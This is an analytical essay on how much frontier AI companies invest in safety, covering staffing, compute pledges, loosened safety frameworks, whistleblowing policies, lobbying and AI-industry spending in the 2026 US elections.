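No frontier AI company seems to publish the share of its staff, money or computing power that goes to safety. The Future of Life Institute asked the companies how many full-time technical staff they had on teams working mainly on safety research. Only Z.ai gave a number, "10+", and it described that team's work as immediate product safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but gave no headcounts.

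Safety headcounts would be hard to compare anyway. An engineer who stops a chatbot from insulting customers and a researcher who studies whether models deceive people might both count as safety staff, but the engineer's work also makes the product easier to sell.

Spending figures are no better. OpenAI told the institute that the OpenAI Foundation will invest at least $1 billion within a year of March 2026. That is about 3% of what the company spent in 2025. But some of the money is for health, and all of it is separate from the company's own safety budget, which could be larger or smaller.

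Publications are easier to count. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project of CSET at Georgetown, estimated in 2024 that about 2% of AI research papers were about safety. But most of those papers come from universities, and companies keep much of their research secret. A company might also publish its safety research because it makes a good impression, while hiding the research that improves its products. Safety would then make up a much larger share of its papers than of its work.

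Just Capital, a nonprofit that studies what the public expects of companies, found that most executives planned to spend 1% to 5% of their AI budgets on safety, while the public wanted more. The finding covers business leaders in general, most of whom buy AI rather than build it, so their budgets don't show what OpenAI or Google spends.

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to controlling superhuman AI, over four years. It created a team, co-led by Jan Leike, to solve the problem in that time. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that the team never got close to 20% and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI disbanded the team that month.

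Chips are scarce, and OpenAI could use the ones the safety team didn't get to train or run products, so this looks like a real conflict between safety and revenue. The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If the company's capacity grew tenfold, the promised chips would fall from 20% of the total to 2%.

### Promises to governments

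In 2023, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models before release and protecting them from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was about 50%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their models' weights from theft. Some of them may have good protection that they don't describe publicly, since publishing the details could help thieves.

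At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks. All five frontier companies did, but six others that signed, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), hadn't done so when Stelling and colleagues finished their study.

A company can publish a framework without following it. When companies were asked how far they had put theirs into practice, OpenAI said the work was in progress, Anthropic and Meta said they had done most of it, and Google DeepMind said it had done all of it. Google DeepMind's answer is less impressive than it seems, because its framework leaves so much to the company's own judgement. For example, it can keep a promise to update its safeguards "if deemed necessary" without changing them.

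### How companies loosened their promises

Several companies have rewritten their frameworks to promise less. Stelling and colleagues compared xAI's February 2025 draft with the final version published that August, and found that xAI had often replaced "would" with "may". xAI also dropped a commitment to let outside experts test the safeguards, and removed the draft's specific limits on dangerous abilities. By then it had released Grok 4, whose results on tests of hacking ability exceeded the draft's limits.

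Google DeepMind's earlier framework treated it as a warning sign if AI could, for example, double the 2020–2024 pace of AI research. The version it published later in 2025 uses only the phrase "substantially accelerating from historical rates". It also lets the company consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose, and no longer names the three internal councils that oversaw the policy.

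Most importantly, Anthropic's February 2026 policy removed its promise to pause unilaterally if it couldn't make a model safe enough. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. One of the institute's reviewers thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

A promise to pause costs a company money only as its models approach the limit, which is when these companies changed their policies. This is what one would expect from a company that never meant to give up revenue.

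A company that cared about safety might do the same if it believed that pausing alone would only let someone worse take the lead. Anthropic published a long explanation of its change, and Stelling and colleagues note that most other revisions came without one. An explanation lets outsiders check the reasoning, but a company can write a good one whatever its motives. Anthropic's later decision to delay a model without waiting for its rivals is better evidence that it would still accept some disadvantage.

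The law may also have played a part. California can now fine a large AI company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, so a lawyer concerned only with avoiding fines would replace "will" with "may". The law could therefore lead companies to make fewer binding promises, even though it makes such promises easier to enforce.

### Whistleblowing policies

Staff who report problems can reveal hidden decisions, so a company's treatment of them affects how much outsiders can learn about its motives. Three of the four indicators in the index's governance area are about whistleblowing. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a full whistleblowing policy, while Meta and Google DeepMind have shared some details or run related services, such as an anonymous hotline.

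The reviewers praised these companies for giving staff several ways to report a concern, including anonymous ones, and for covering subjects such as breaches of the safety framework. But even the best policies scored at or near zero on some of the stages that follow a report, which include standards for investigating a complaint.

A policy requires little of a company until somebody uses it. The reviewers found that Meta had enforced an agreement barring a person from criticising it, and they mentioned complaints of retaliation at Google DeepMind and an allegedly unfair dismissal at OpenAI. Complaints and allegations aren't proof, and staff who feel safe may complain more than staff who are afraid to speak.

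xAI did well on paper. Stelling and colleagues gave it 75% for promising to protect staff who report breaches of its framework, compared with 25% for OpenAI, whose framework made no promise against retaliation. Yet the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave xAI an F for governance as a whole. A customer who read only the frameworks could easily pick the wrong company to trust.

### Lobbying for and against safety laws

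Lobbying is useful evidence because companies do it largely out of sight of their customers, and American law makes them report what they spend. But total spending doesn't show which side a company is on, and Google and Meta also lobby on matters such as advertising and competition law. digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* reports Financial Times figures for the first half of 2026, and Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, gives Meta's for the third quarter. The last column of the table is based on the judgements of the institute's reviewers.

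| Company | Federal lobbying in 2026 | Position on safety laws |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $3.53 million (January to June) | Generally supportive |
| OpenAI | $2.22 million (January to June) | Opposed California's law on safety frameworks and changed its position on an Illinois bill within a month |
| Google | About $6.5 million (January to June) | "Largely uncooperative" |
| Meta | $5.9 million (July to September) | Hostile, though its attitude to risk has begun to shift |
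| xAI | No comparable figure | Mostly silent, though Musk personally supported an earlier California bill |

Anthropic nearly tripled its lobbying spending compared with a year earlier, and OpenAI nearly doubled its own. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that the rise continued from July to September, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61% more than in the same months of 2025.

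Google shows why it helps to look at lobbying as well as speeches. The reviewers saw a gap between what Demis Hassabis tells the public about AI's dangers and how Google behaves in politics. Hassabis may still be sincere, since he runs only one division of Alphabet and may not control its lobbyists. But if Alphabet works against the rules he seems to want, his sincerity does little to make its behaviour safer.

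### Money in the 2026 elections

Much larger sums went into elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to political groups linked to the industry ahead of the November midterms. Much of it went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 seats in Congress, most of it from two rival networks.

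Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, according to Stan, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife also made large donations. The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic has given at least $20 million to a nonprofit tied to Public First, on condition that the nonprofit doesn't spend it on elections. The condition matters less than it seems, because a gift that pays for policy work can free other donors' money for campaigns.

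By late June, groups that wanted stronger AI rules had outspent groups that wanted lighter ones, by nearly $28 million to $22 million, according to Fortune (2026). The biggest fight was over a Democratic congressional primary in New York, where one candidate, Alex Bores, had co-written the state's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million to help him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so it isn't clear that Leading the Future got a friendlier politician.

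After that, the network mostly avoided close races. The most it spent on a competitive seat in November was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Stan reports that most of the Republicans either network supported also lost. In October, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

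Brockman and Amodei gave their own money, so their donations aren't company decisions. Still, the leaders of two companies in nearly the same market funded opposite sides of the same debate, which is hard to explain if the market determines what AI companies want. But they may just disagree about which laws would be good for business, and critics say that Anthropic wants rules its smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow. Anthropic's $20 million was only about 0.1% of its revenue from July to September. The donations are good evidence that these leaders want different laws, but weak evidence that either company would give up much profit to get them.
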